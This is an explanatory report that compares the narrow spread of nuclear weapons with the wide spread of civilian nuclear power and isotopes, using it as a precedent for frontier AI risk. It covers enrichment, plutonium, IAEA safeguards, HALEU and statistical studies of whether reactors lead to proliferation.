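# Nuclear arsenals as a risk held by few states, and the comparison with frontier AI

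## What nuclear weapons and civilian nuclear technology have in common

Nuclear weapons and civilian nuclear technology both rely on nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission at the end of 1938, and the United States used it to build a bomb within seven years. More than thirty countries now make electricity from fission, more than fifty run research reactors, and hospitals use the radioactive substances that those reactors produce. The spread of these civilian uses to more countries and users, or civilian nuclear diffusion, has gone on for some seventy years, but only nine states now possess nuclear weapons.

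The comparison with artificial intelligence comes from a dispute over whether the slow spread of AI through the economy gives much protection. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that this slow spread also slows AI's effects. But if the gravest risks come from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, released or not, a few developers and governments could create those risks however slowly everyone else adopts the technology. Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent for a danger that so few actors control.

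### One reaction, two materials

A chain reaction starts when a neutron strikes the nucleus of a heavy atom and splits it. The split releases energy and two or three more neutrons, each of which may split another nucleus. Whether the reaction grows, holds steady or dies out depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons from each split that cause another. In a power reactor running steadily, operators hold *k* at 1, so the reaction sustains itself at a constant rate, and its heat makes steam that drives a turbine. Bangladesh's first power reactor, Rooppur 1, reached this self-sustaining state on 11 October 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Bangladesh's Rooppur 1 supplies country's first nuclear energy* (2026).

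In a bomb, *k* comes close to 2 for an instant. The number of fissions then doubles with each generation of neutrons, and a generation lasts about a hundred-millionth of a second. A kilogram of uranium, slightly more than the amount that fissioned over Hiroshima, holds about 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms. Some eighty doublings are enough to split them all, which takes less than a millionth of a second.

Few substances can sustain a fission chain reaction, and the world's nuclear arsenals depend on two of them, highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. Both are called fissile material. Every nuclear weapon needs at least one of them, including hydrogen bombs, which use a fission bomb as a trigger.

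Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that fissions readily. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Modern plants turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, where the heavier molecules drift towards the wall. The lighter fraction passes from machine to machine until it reaches the required concentration, which is 3 to 5 per cent for most power reactors and typically about 90 per cent for weapons.

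Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside any reactor with uranium fuel, when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and decays within days into plutonium-239. Reprocessing extracts the plutonium by dissolving the used fuel in acid and separating it chemically. Civilian programmes do this as well as military ones, since recovered plutonium can go back into reactor fuel. According to an international inventory reported by ICJT (2026), a Slovenian nuclear training centre, power plants have produced about 448,000 tonnes of used fuel, and the industry has reprocessed roughly 126,000 tonnes of it.

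Research reactors produce neutrons rather than electricity and are small, typically generating no more than 100 megawatts of heat. According to the IAEA (the International Atomic Energy Agency), operators use them to test materials, train staff and make radioisotopes such as molybdenum-99 for medical imaging and lutetium-177 for treating cancer. Molybdenum-99 is one of the fragments that a uranium-235 nucleus can leave when it splits, so a hospital scan may depend on fission, the same process that releases energy in a nuclear explosion.

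### The two counts

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel (Kristensen and Korda 2026). *World nuclear forces*, their chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, puts the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, available for use, and most of the rest were retired American and Russian weapons awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 of the stockpiled warheads were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

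Of the nine nuclear-armed states, the United States and Russia have about 83 per cent of the stockpiled warheads, and the other seven together have roughly 1,650. China has about 620 of these and is adding more faster than any other state, while North Korea has perhaps 60, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). The world total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads. SIPRI's estimate of the usable stockpile rose by about 130 in a year.

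The civilian count is less certain. The IAEA's *Nuclear Technology Review 2025* (2025) lists 417 power reactors in 31 member states at the end of 2024. WISE International (2026), a group that campaigns against nuclear power, also counts 31 countries on 1 January 2026, one fewer than a year before, because Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. Taiwan is not a member of the IAEA, which probably explains why the two figures agree. Reactor totals range from 404 to the "about 440" in the World Nuclear Association's *Plans For New Reactors Worldwide*, and much of the spread comes from idle plants. In January 2026, the IAEA's reactor database listed 415 reactors in operation and another 23 in suspended operation.

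Bangladesh has since begun supplying nuclear electricity on a trial basis. World Nuclear News reported that Rooppur 1 supplied its first electricity on 17 November 2026, at 350 of its 1,200 megawatts, for a test of eight to ten hours. Regular commercial supply at full capacity is to follow a ten-month trial. Türkiye had not yet produced nuclear electricity by mid-November. World Nuclear News' *Akkuyu 1 fuel loading 'could start next month'* (2026) reports that the head of Rosatom, the Russian state company behind both plants, hoped to start loading fuel at Akkuyu in December and to deliver electricity in January or February. The number of countries with nuclear electricity is therefore 31, or 32 if Bangladesh's trial connection counts.

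Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states also have nuclear power reactors. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. Another 25 countries, counting Bangladesh, have nuclear electricity but no nuclear weapons of their own.

Research reactors have spread further. The IAEA counted 234 in 54 countries at the end of 2024, including a few in temporary shutdown. Its count of research reactors of every status, from planned to long closed, is 847 in 72 countries (Christensen, 2025, *Research Reactor Safety*). Medical uses are the most widespread. The IAEA's *Advances in Nuclear Medicine Mean Patient Protection Needs Strengthening* estimates that doctors carry out about 40 million diagnostic procedures with radioactive substances each year.

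The IAEA lists another 37 countries that are starting or considering a nuclear power programme, and 14 of them have decided to go ahead. If all 14 finish, about 45 countries will make electricity from fission.

### From one industry to a bargain

In 1946, the people who knew nuclear technology best did not expect so many more countries to have civilian nuclear technology than nuclear weapons. Early that year, the US government asked a board of consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the board, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos weapons laboratory during the war, supplied much of its thinking. The board answered to a committee under Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, published that March, called the peaceful and military development of atomic energy "interchangeable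 and interdependent" over much of their course. Both need uranium mines and can use the same enrichment plants and reactors, so a country with a full civilian industry would already have most of what it needed for a weapons programme.

The board therefore thought that inspection would fail if each nation ran its own plants and promised to make no bombs, because rivalry would push governments to keep the weapons option open and inspectors would have to judge what a lawful plant was really for. It proposed to divide activities by danger instead. An international authority would own the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium in quantity, and nations could have the rest, such as research with isotopes. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose, and other governments would have a clear warning. Bernard Baruch took a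 version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, with penalties that no great power could veto, but the Soviet Union refused it.

The system that followed was closer to the one the board had rejected. By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs, and the United States had few nuclear secrets left to protect. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly that December, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their fissile material to an international agency for use in electricity, farming and medicine. The common pool stayed small, but the United States, and soon others, began to supply research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries under agreements between governments.

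The agency opened in 1957 as the IAEA. Its statute requires it to promote atomic energy for "peace, health and prosperity throughout the world" and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help is not used for military purposes. The tension between sharing nuclear technology and controlling it was clear by the time India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor from Canada.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 turned this practice into a bargain to limit proliferation (the spread of nuclear weapons, or of programmes to build them, to more states). The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other parties give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, they keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the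 five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Nearly every country has joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, so four of the nine nuclear arsenals belong to states outside the treaty.

Disarmament is the part of the deal under most strain. In May 2026, the treaty's review conference became the third in a row to end without an agreed final document. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, called this "another blow to the grand bargain".

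The inspections, called safeguards, work much like an audit. A government declares what nuclear material it has and where. IAEA inspectors then weigh and sample the material, install seals and cameras, and compare their findings with the government's records. They aim to notice in good time if a "significant quantity" goes missing, which is roughly the amount needed for a first bomb (8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium). They can report a violation but have no power to stop it. Safeguards used to concentrate on material that governments had declared, which proved a serious gap in 1991, when inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq. The agency has since asked states to accept an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. In the five nuclear-weapon states, safeguards are voluntary and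 do not cover the weapons.

Separate treaties between Washington and Moscow limited the largest arsenals. The last of these, New START (2010), allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, as counted under the treaty's own rules, and required both to exchange data on their forces, although Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026, and no treaty now caps the American and Russian arsenals. As Kristensen and Korda point out, outsiders have also lost a source of official figures, and have to work from what they can observe of each state's forces and how much fissile material it has probably produced.

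### Three meanings of "independent"

Nine states have nuclear weapons, while 32, or 54 by another count, have civilian nuclear technology. One might conclude that the nuclear danger has been independent of the spread of civilian technology, but that claim could mean three things, and each needs different evidence.

The claim could be about holders, meaning that the number of nuclear-armed states does not follow the number of civilian users. The totals only suggest this. The 25 countries with power reactors and no bomb show that reactors do not lead inevitably to weapons. Israel and North Korea, which both made their plutonium in smaller reactors, show that a state can arm itself without a nuclear power industry. But the totals don't establish whether a civilian programme makes a weapons programme more likely, or why so many fewer states have weapons than civilian programmes. If the NPT and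 safeguards have held down the number of nuclear-armed states, then the two numbers are independent because of policy, and that could change if the policy lapsed.

It could also mean that the chance of someone using a nuclear weapon in a given year does not depend on how many countries have reactors or isotopes. When Rooppur 1 joined the grid, the warheads on high alert stayed in place under the same commanders and warning systems. The spread of civilian technology can still affect the chance of war indirectly, by increasing the number of states with nuclear weapons or by causing a crisis over what a plant is for. Israel bombed a research reactor in Iraq in 1981 because it suspected the reactor would be used to make weapons. But the chance of war can also change greatly while the number of nuclear-armed states stays the same, as relations between them worsen or their forces go on higher alert,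 so evidence about that number does not settle whether civilian technology affects the chance of war.

The last possibility is that the damage from a nuclear war, and the list of countries that suffer it, do not depend on who uses nuclear technology in peacetime. Fallout and smoke cross borders, and having no reactors or bombs does not protect a country from them. Reactors do bring a danger of their own, which grows with their number. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 spread radiation across Europe and contaminated a third of Belarus (Leicester, Corbet and Bonaparte, 2026, *More countries are turning to nuclear power 40 years after the Chernobyl disaster*). This risk is different from that of nuclear war and much smaller, but the two can combine because a power station can become a target. Russian forces have captured the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, and a nuclear strike on a working reactor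 would add the reactor's radioactive contents to the fallout from the bomb.

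## What separates reactor fuel and medical isotopes from bomb material

A country can run power reactors for decades without having any material usable in a bomb. The fuel it buys is too dilute, and the plutonium that forms during use stays mixed into the fuel. To get weapons material, the country would need a plant to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel, and few countries have either kind.

### From the mine to the reactor

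Uranium passes through several plants on its way to a reactor. A mill near the mine crushes the ore and extracts a concentrate called yellowcake. A conversion plant purifies the yellowcake and turns it into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when warmed. An enrichment plant then raises the share of uranium-235, and a fuel factory presses the product into ceramic pellets and seals them in metal rods. Canada's CANDU reactors can run on natural uranium, without enrichment, because they slow their neutrons with heavy water, which absorbs very few of them.

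Under the standard agreements described in the IAEA's safeguards glossary, inspectors do not apply full safeguards to uranium mining and milling. Full safeguards start once the uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel.

A power programme and a weapons programme need the same things until the uranium reaches the enrichment plant, where their requirements diverge. The IAEA classes uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 as low-enriched, and uranium with 20 per cent or more as highly enriched "direct use" material. The same kind of centrifuge can produce both, so inspectors at an enrichment plant have to check how far the operator enriches the uranium as well as how much goes in and out.

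### Why most of the work comes first

Enriching uranium from 0.7 to 5 per cent uranium-235 takes more work than going from 5 to 90 per cent, even though the percentage rises far less. This is because enrichment consists of removing uranium-238, and most of it has to be removed at the start. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 5 per cent, a plant must remove about 860 of the other 993, leaving 140 atoms. To reach 90 per cent, it then has to remove only about 132 more.

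That count is approximate, since real plants lose some uranium-235 in their waste and the effort per atom varies. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, the physicist Holdren calculates the example in these units and finds that enriching uranium to 5 per cent takes 71 per cent of the work needed to reach 93 per cent. Reaching 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of the work, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

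A large power reactor also needs far more enrichment than a small arsenal does. Holdren puts the needs of one such reactor at about 146,000 SWU a year. Pakistan's military plant at Kahuta has a capacity of 30,000 to 45,000 SWU a year, and the plant that North Korea revealed in 2010 has 8,000 to 16,000, according to figures that the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts, prepared for SIPRI's 2026 yearbook. A country that enriches fuel for even one reactor therefore has more than enough capacity for a weapons programme, while a reactor that runs on imported fuel adds no enrichment capacity. This is why the long dispute over Iran has centred on its enrichment plants and much less on its one power reactor, whose fuel Russia supplies and takes back after use.

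### Plutonium in used fuel

The plutonium that forms in a reactor makes up about 1 per cent of the used fuel from light-water reactors, the most common type, and about 0.4 per cent of that from heavy-water and gas-cooled reactors. Each year, a large light-water reactor takes in about 20 tonnes of fuel and so discharges roughly 200 kilograms of plutonium.

The plutonium in used fuel is spread through material so radioactive that people can handle it only under water or behind thick shielding. To make a weapon from it, a country would first have to separate the plutonium in a reprocessing plant, which Holdren considers more demanding and dangerous than an enrichment plant, and harder to hide. A country that stores its used fuel or returns it to the supplier has no separated plutonium.

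The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation plays down power reactors as a source of plutonium on the ground that a bomb's worth would take very long to accumulate, which is hard to accept at a production rate of 200 kilograms a year. The quality of the plutonium doesn't offer much protection either. Weapon designers prefer plutonium with more than 90 per cent plutonium-239, and used power-reactor fuel typically has 50 to 60 per cent, but the International Panel on Fissile Materials says this mixture is usable even in a first-generation weapon. Most countries with reactors lack the means to separate the plutonium from the used fuel.

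Governments that have paid for reprocessing have built up very large stocks of plutonium. The world had about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), but only 140 tonnes was in weapons or available for them. Roughly 330 tonnes was civilian plutonium belonging to Britain, France, Russia and states without nuclear weapons. By contrast, about 1,100 of the world's 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium are in weapons or available for them.

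### What a significant quantity measures

The IAEA expresses its inspection goals in significant quantities. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into metal parts for a weapon, assuming everything else was already built, tested and ready.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound |
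| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months |

People often mistake these amounts for the minimum that a bomb requires, an error Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The figure allows for losses in processing, and it differs from a critical mass, the amount that can just sustain a chain reaction. For plutonium, the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms, half the IAEA's figure.

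The figures determine how often inspectors visit, since they need to return before anyone could divert a significant quantity unnoticed. The choice of figure is partly political. Moore points out that if the IAEA, which is already short of money, adopted the American figure for plutonium, it would have to inspect about twice as often.

States without nuclear weapons together have at least 4 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, or about 160 significant quantities, all under safeguards. Japan owns 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, or more than 5,500 significant quantities, although four-fifths of it is stored in Britain and France.

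### Hospital isotopes and research reactors

Hospitals handle intensely radioactive substances every day, but none of these could produce a nuclear explosion, because a substance can be radioactive without being able to sustain a chain reaction. An atom of molybdenum-99 or cobalt-60 decays at its own rate, whatever the atoms around it do, and its decay does not release neutrons that would split other atoms. Putting more of the substance in one place produces more heat and radiation, but never a chain reaction. The IAEA's glossary lists uranium-233, uranium-235, plutonium-239 and plutonium-241 as examples of fissile isotopes, and hospitals use none of them for scans or treatment. A state can even ask the IAEA to exempt some plutonium from safeguards, if it is more than 80 per cent plutonium-238, a strong source of heat that engineers have used to power spacecraft.

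A stolen radiation source is dangerous because it can contaminate people and places. In 1987, scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine, and four people died from exposure to the caesium-137 inside. A "dirty bomb" would use ordinary explosives to scatter a source. It could make a neighbourhood unusable for years, but the blast would come only from the explosives.

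The link between medicine and weapons material was in how producers made the isotopes. Designers of research reactors wanted intense neutron beams from a small core, and weapons-grade uranium fits the most uranium-235 into the least space. Makers of molybdenum-99 put highly enriched uranium targets into reactors because more uranium-235 in each target yields more of the isotope. According to Physics Today's *Reactor conversions need time, not more money*, Canada's main isotope reactor was still using American highly enriched uranium in its targets as it approached closure in March 2018.

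The United States had encouraged such uses by exporting the fuel, but in 1978 it began helping operators switch to low-enriched fuel. The switch is difficult because low-enriched uranium contains a smaller share of uranium-235, so engineers need a denser fuel to fit enough of it into the same space. The main worry is theft, since research reactors often have weaker security than military stores. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) describes the goal as making a bomb so much harder to build that perhaps only states could do it.

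The programme is well past halfway. The NNSA, the US agency in charge of both warheads and non-proliferation work, counts a research assembly at Kyoto University as the 111th reactor or facility to convert or shut down. World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors* gives an IAEA count, probably a few years older, of 99 converted or closed and 72 still running on highly enriched uranium, many of them for scientific reasons. If the two lists cover the same reactors, about 60 are left. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Final Stretch* (2020) reports that 33 countries and Taiwan had got rid of all their highly enriched uranium by April 2020.

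The remaining conversions are slow. Kazakhstan has made experimental low-enriched fuel for its IGR reactor but was still planning the next steps in early 2026, as the National Nuclear Center of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *Advances in IGR Reactor Conversion Program* (2026) reports. Germany declared 0.42 tonnes of highly enriched uranium in research reactors at the end of 2024, up slightly from a year earlier, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026).

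### Who enriches and who reprocesses

In the SIPRI yearbook, the International Panel on Fissile Materials lists 14 states with significant enrichment plants and 10 with significant reprocessing plants. Several of these plants are closed, unfinished or of uncertain status.

| | Enrichment | Reprocessing |
|---|---|---|
| Operating, in nuclear-armed states | China, France, India, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, United States |
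| Operating, in other states | Brazil, Germany, Netherlands | None |
| Closed, unfinished or uncertain | Argentina, Iran, Japan | Japan, United Kingdom |

Twelve states therefore operate at least one of the two kinds of plant, including all nine nuclear-armed states. No state without nuclear weapons now runs a significant reprocessing plant, though Japan plans to open one in 2027 after many postponements. Of the 32 countries with nuclear electricity, 23 operate neither kind of plant. Germany has closed its power reactors but still enriches uranium for other countries' reactors.

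The states with these plants match the nuclear-armed states much more closely than the states with reactors do. This shows which part of the civilian industry to watch, but not that the plants lead to weapons, because several governments built them in order to make weapons.

A few countries hold most of the world's enrichment capacity. Russia supplies about 44 per cent of enrichment services worldwide, according to the US Department of Energy. The industry is growing fast, but mainly in countries that already enrich. Zhang (2026) reports that China has two more large plants due to start from late 2026, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026) describes projects in France, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. So far, existing suppliers have gained business as more reactors have been built in more countries.

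### Could more countries build centrifuges?

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that most countries could manage enrichment, so its difficulty does not explain why the list is short. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had advised the US State Department, studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He concludes that the technical characteristics of the basic gas centrifuge, which dates from the 1960s, are "within reach of nearly all states" without foreign help or any material that export controls could block.

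The tools needed for such work were at the forefront of engineering in the 1950s, but Kemp thinks they had stopped being a real obstacle by the end of the 1980s. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp said a state must still be able to run a research and development programme. Libya failed at this, and Iraq may have too. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently, and many of them, including Italy and Sweden, never built nuclear weapons.

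This is a problem for supply controls, the export rules that the main nuclear suppliers use to try to keep sensitive equipment from spreading. These controls are based on the assumption that a state seeking a bomb has to import what it needs. If Kemp is right, they can stop only the states that are worst at organising the work. Kemp adds that a secret centrifuge plant is extremely hard to detect, and wants governments to focus on states' reasons for seeking nuclear weapons, which are often fear of an enemy or a desire for status.

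Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, thinks Kemp's argument deserves a serious debate but doubts that one article will settle a question that has divided American experts since 1945. The short list of enriching states doesn't settle it either, because the list would be short if controls worked, but also if most countries could build centrifuges and found it easier to buy fuel. Italy and Sweden support Kemp's argument, because they had the technology and stopped. But even if a state could build centrifuges on its own, controls may delay it by years, and its attempts to buy parts may reveal what it is doing. Some states took the quicker route and bought from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

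Kemp's case is also specific to centrifuges. Laser enrichment has proved much harder. Acton writes in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* that the main American enrichment company gave up its laser programme in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion. Another company now plans a commercial laser plant in Kentucky.

### Reactors that need richer fuel

Many new reactor designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), usually defined as containing 10 to 20 per cent uranium-235. This fuel allows smaller reactors that run longer between refuellings. Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, gives the amounts involved as hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes.

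In *Science*, Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued that the 20 per cent enrichment line is too high, because the practical limit for weapons is lower. If so, the spread of reactors that run on HALEU would bring weapon-usable material into ordinary trade, which today's power reactors have not done. The Union of Concerned Scientists, where Lyman works, wants a US interagency security review to set restrictions before HALEU becomes a standard fuel.

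Specialists disagree about how enriched uranium must be to make a practical weapon. The International Panel on Fissile Materials accepts that uranium enriched above 10 per cent could be enough. Holdren calls a bomb made from 20 per cent enriched uranium theoretically possible but "hardly practical", because it would take so much material. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, raised objections in its *Open letter to Science* (2024), though it agreed that the risks need continual evaluation. Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, replied that the risk depends on the type of reactor and on the enrichment, quantity and form of its fuel. She was preparing to commission a study from the National Academies, according to the Panel's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025).

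Part of the critics' case holds even if nobody could use HALEU in a bomb as it is. Enriching uranium to just below 20 per cent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a country with a stock of HALEU could get there with a much smaller plant than it would need if it started from ordinary fuel. Yet the IAEA applies the same significant quantity and the same conversion time to HALEU and ordinary fuel. Switching the Kyoto assembly to HALEU reduced the risk because it replaced weapons-grade uranium, but in a power reactor HALEU would replace fuel enriched to 5 per cent and so increase the risk.

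Little HALEU is available yet. The American plant at Piketon, Ohio, can make about 900 kilograms a year, so supplying a reactor that needed 10 tonnes would take eleven years. Its operator plans another set of centrifuges that would produce 6 tonnes a year, and a British plant is due to make up to 27 tonnes a year from 2031. The NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026) reports that the agency is also diluting surplus highly enriched uranium into HALEU for industry.

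## Whether countries with nuclear power have gone on to build weapons

Most countries with reactors cannot make weapons material, but a nuclear power programme might still bring a government closer to a bomb. The programme trains nuclear engineers and leaves plutonium in the used fuel. Its officials may push for a weapons programme to gain money and prestige. Nuclear power also gives the government a peaceful reason to build an enrichment plant, which the NPT allows. If these effects are large, we would expect countries with nuclear power to have tried to build weapons more often than other countries.

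In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), the political scientist Nicholas Miller tested whether nuclear energy programs lead countries to build weapons and found no clear evidence that they do.

### Miller's count

Miller counts a country as having a power programme once it has a power reactor in operation or under construction. For weapons, Miller uses a list by another political scientist, Christopher Way, which gives the year each government began to pursue them. To count as pursuing weapons, a government must have gone beyond considering them and taken an important step, such as a cabinet-level decision or work on technology that has no other use.

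By these definitions, 28 countries had a power programme at some time between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued weapons. Several of them, including Finland, Japan and Ukraine, had dangerous neighbours. The figure is slightly high because it counts Czechoslovakia as well as both of its successor states, and because four of the 28 (Austria, Cuba, the Philippines and Poland) never operated a power reactor.

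Seventeen countries have pursued nuclear weapons since 1954, when the first power reactor was connected to a grid. Australia, China, Egypt, Iraq, Israel, Libya and Syria did so without a power programme. France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan began building power reactors only after they had started pursuing weapons. Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan started their power programmes first. Of these five, only Argentina had a power reactor running when it began pursuing weapons, and scholars disagree about whether it ever wanted a bomb.

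These totals don't account for how long each country had reactors, so Miller also calculated the chance that a country would start a weapons programme in a given year between 1954 and 2000. Multiplying each rate by the number of country-years it covers gives the number of programmes started.

| Situation in a given year | Country-years | Yearly chance of a start | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |
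| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |
| Neither | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |

Countries with a running reactor started weapons programmes slightly less often than the rest. The p-value is 0.70, so if reactors made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 70 per cent of the time. But when reactors under construction count as well, countries with a power programme started weapons programmes at two and a half times the rate of the others, with a p-value of 0.10.

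### How much depends on one country

Each comparison uses the same 15 starts, so reclassifying a single country can change the result. Pakistan's first power reactor began operating in December 1972, eleven months after its weapons programme started. If the reactor had opened two years earlier, the first comparison would be 2 starts against 13, and countries with running reactors would have the higher rate (0.34 against 0.23 per cent).

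The broader comparison is just as sensitive to individual cases. Work on Iran's reactor at Bushehr began in 1975, but the war with Iraq had halted it by the time Iran started its weapons programme. Excluding Iran changes the tally from 4 against 11 to 3 against 11. Excluding Argentina as well makes it 2 against 11, and the rates are then nearly equal (0.26 and 0.20 per cent).

The tally could also move the other way. Miller compares each start with the reactors that the country had a year earlier, which is probably why the count includes only four of the five countries with earlier power programmes. Including the fifth would make the tally 5 against 10 and lower the p-value to about 0.015, which researchers would normally call significant.

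Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which could itself make weapons easier to build. Miller therefore ran nine regression models, using three measures of a power programme and three sets of controls. Countries with power programmes were less likely to pursue weapons in seven of the models, but the effect was not statistically significant in any of the nine. When the model counts reactors under construction and controls for wealth and industry, a power programme raises the estimated odds of starting a weapons programme by about 40 per cent, while industrial capacity multiplies them by seven.

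Miller accepts that any effect is hard to detect with so few cases, but argues that a large effect should still have produced large positive estimates. That is fair for the models with controls, but the raw numbers rule out much less. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the broader comparison runs from 0.8 to 8 times the rate of other countries.

Success rates show a similar pattern. Of the nine countries that had a power programme by the end of their weapons effort, four got the bomb, compared with three of the eight without one. Miller puts North Korea among the eight because its only true power reactors were two that an American-led consortium had begun but not finished. Counting North Korea among the countries with a power programme would change the success rates from 44 per cent with a programme and 38 per cent without one to 50 and 29 per cent.

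### Why other studies find a link

Other researchers have found that civilian nuclear help does spread weapons. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they also faced a security threat. The risk rose even with help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann's later book, *Atomic Assistance* (2012), separated the agreements by type and found that countries with agreements on nuclear power were also more likely to pursue weapons.

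Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) looked at a narrower category, "sensitive" assistance, which includes bomb designs and technology for enrichment and reprocessing, and found that countries that received it were more likely to acquire weapons. This is the least surprising of the results, since such help supplies what most power programmes lack. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) found a similar pattern for IAEA technical aid for producing or processing nuclear fuel.

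Miller and Fuhrmann disagree partly because they measure different things. Miller counts power reactors and leaves out research reactors, training and agreements that never led to a power reactor. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began a power reactor. They include Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, five of the seven countries that pursued weapons without a power programme. These five are evidence in Miller's data that a weapons effort does not need nuclear power, but in Fuhrmann's they can be evidence that civilian help encourages such an effort, provided that the help came first.

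Both findings could be true. A country usually gets training, a research reactor and contacts with foreign laboratories years before it starts building a power station, and by then it may already have the knowledge a weapons programme needs. But governments that already want a bomb may also seek out civilian help, in which case the agreements would come before the weapons programmes without causing them.

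The same difficulty affects research on whether the NPT works. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, examines whether statistics can answer that question. Weapons programmes are secret, so their dates are uncertain, and there are so few that small changes in how they are coded can alter the findings. More fundamentally, governments choose whether to join the treaty, and those that never wanted a bomb lose nothing by joining.

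Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to get round this by comparing members with non-members that resembled them in other ways. They put the yearly chance of pursuing weapons at 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members. CSIS considers this the most credible estimate so far, but a government that secretly wants weapons will hide the facts that researchers would need to match it correctly. The same objection applies to Miller's results, because governments also choose whether to build reactors. Together these studies make it unlikely that power reactors have a very strong effect, but they can't rule out a moderate effect, or a real risk from nuclear help in general.

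### Detection and sanctions

Miller agrees that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that they also make it politically harder and that the two effects roughly cancel out.

Part of the political difficulty is that a power programme attracts other governments' attention. It has large, visible sites, a steady trade with foreign companies and, usually, safeguards. Miller checked 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of weapons programmes in 15 countries. The assessments underestimated progress 15 per cent of the time when the country had a power programme and 52 per cent of the time when it didn't. Power programmes seem to have made intelligence agencies more suspicious, but assessments of countries that had them were hardly more accurate overall, because they overestimated progress 48 per cent of the time, against 15 per cent for other countries.

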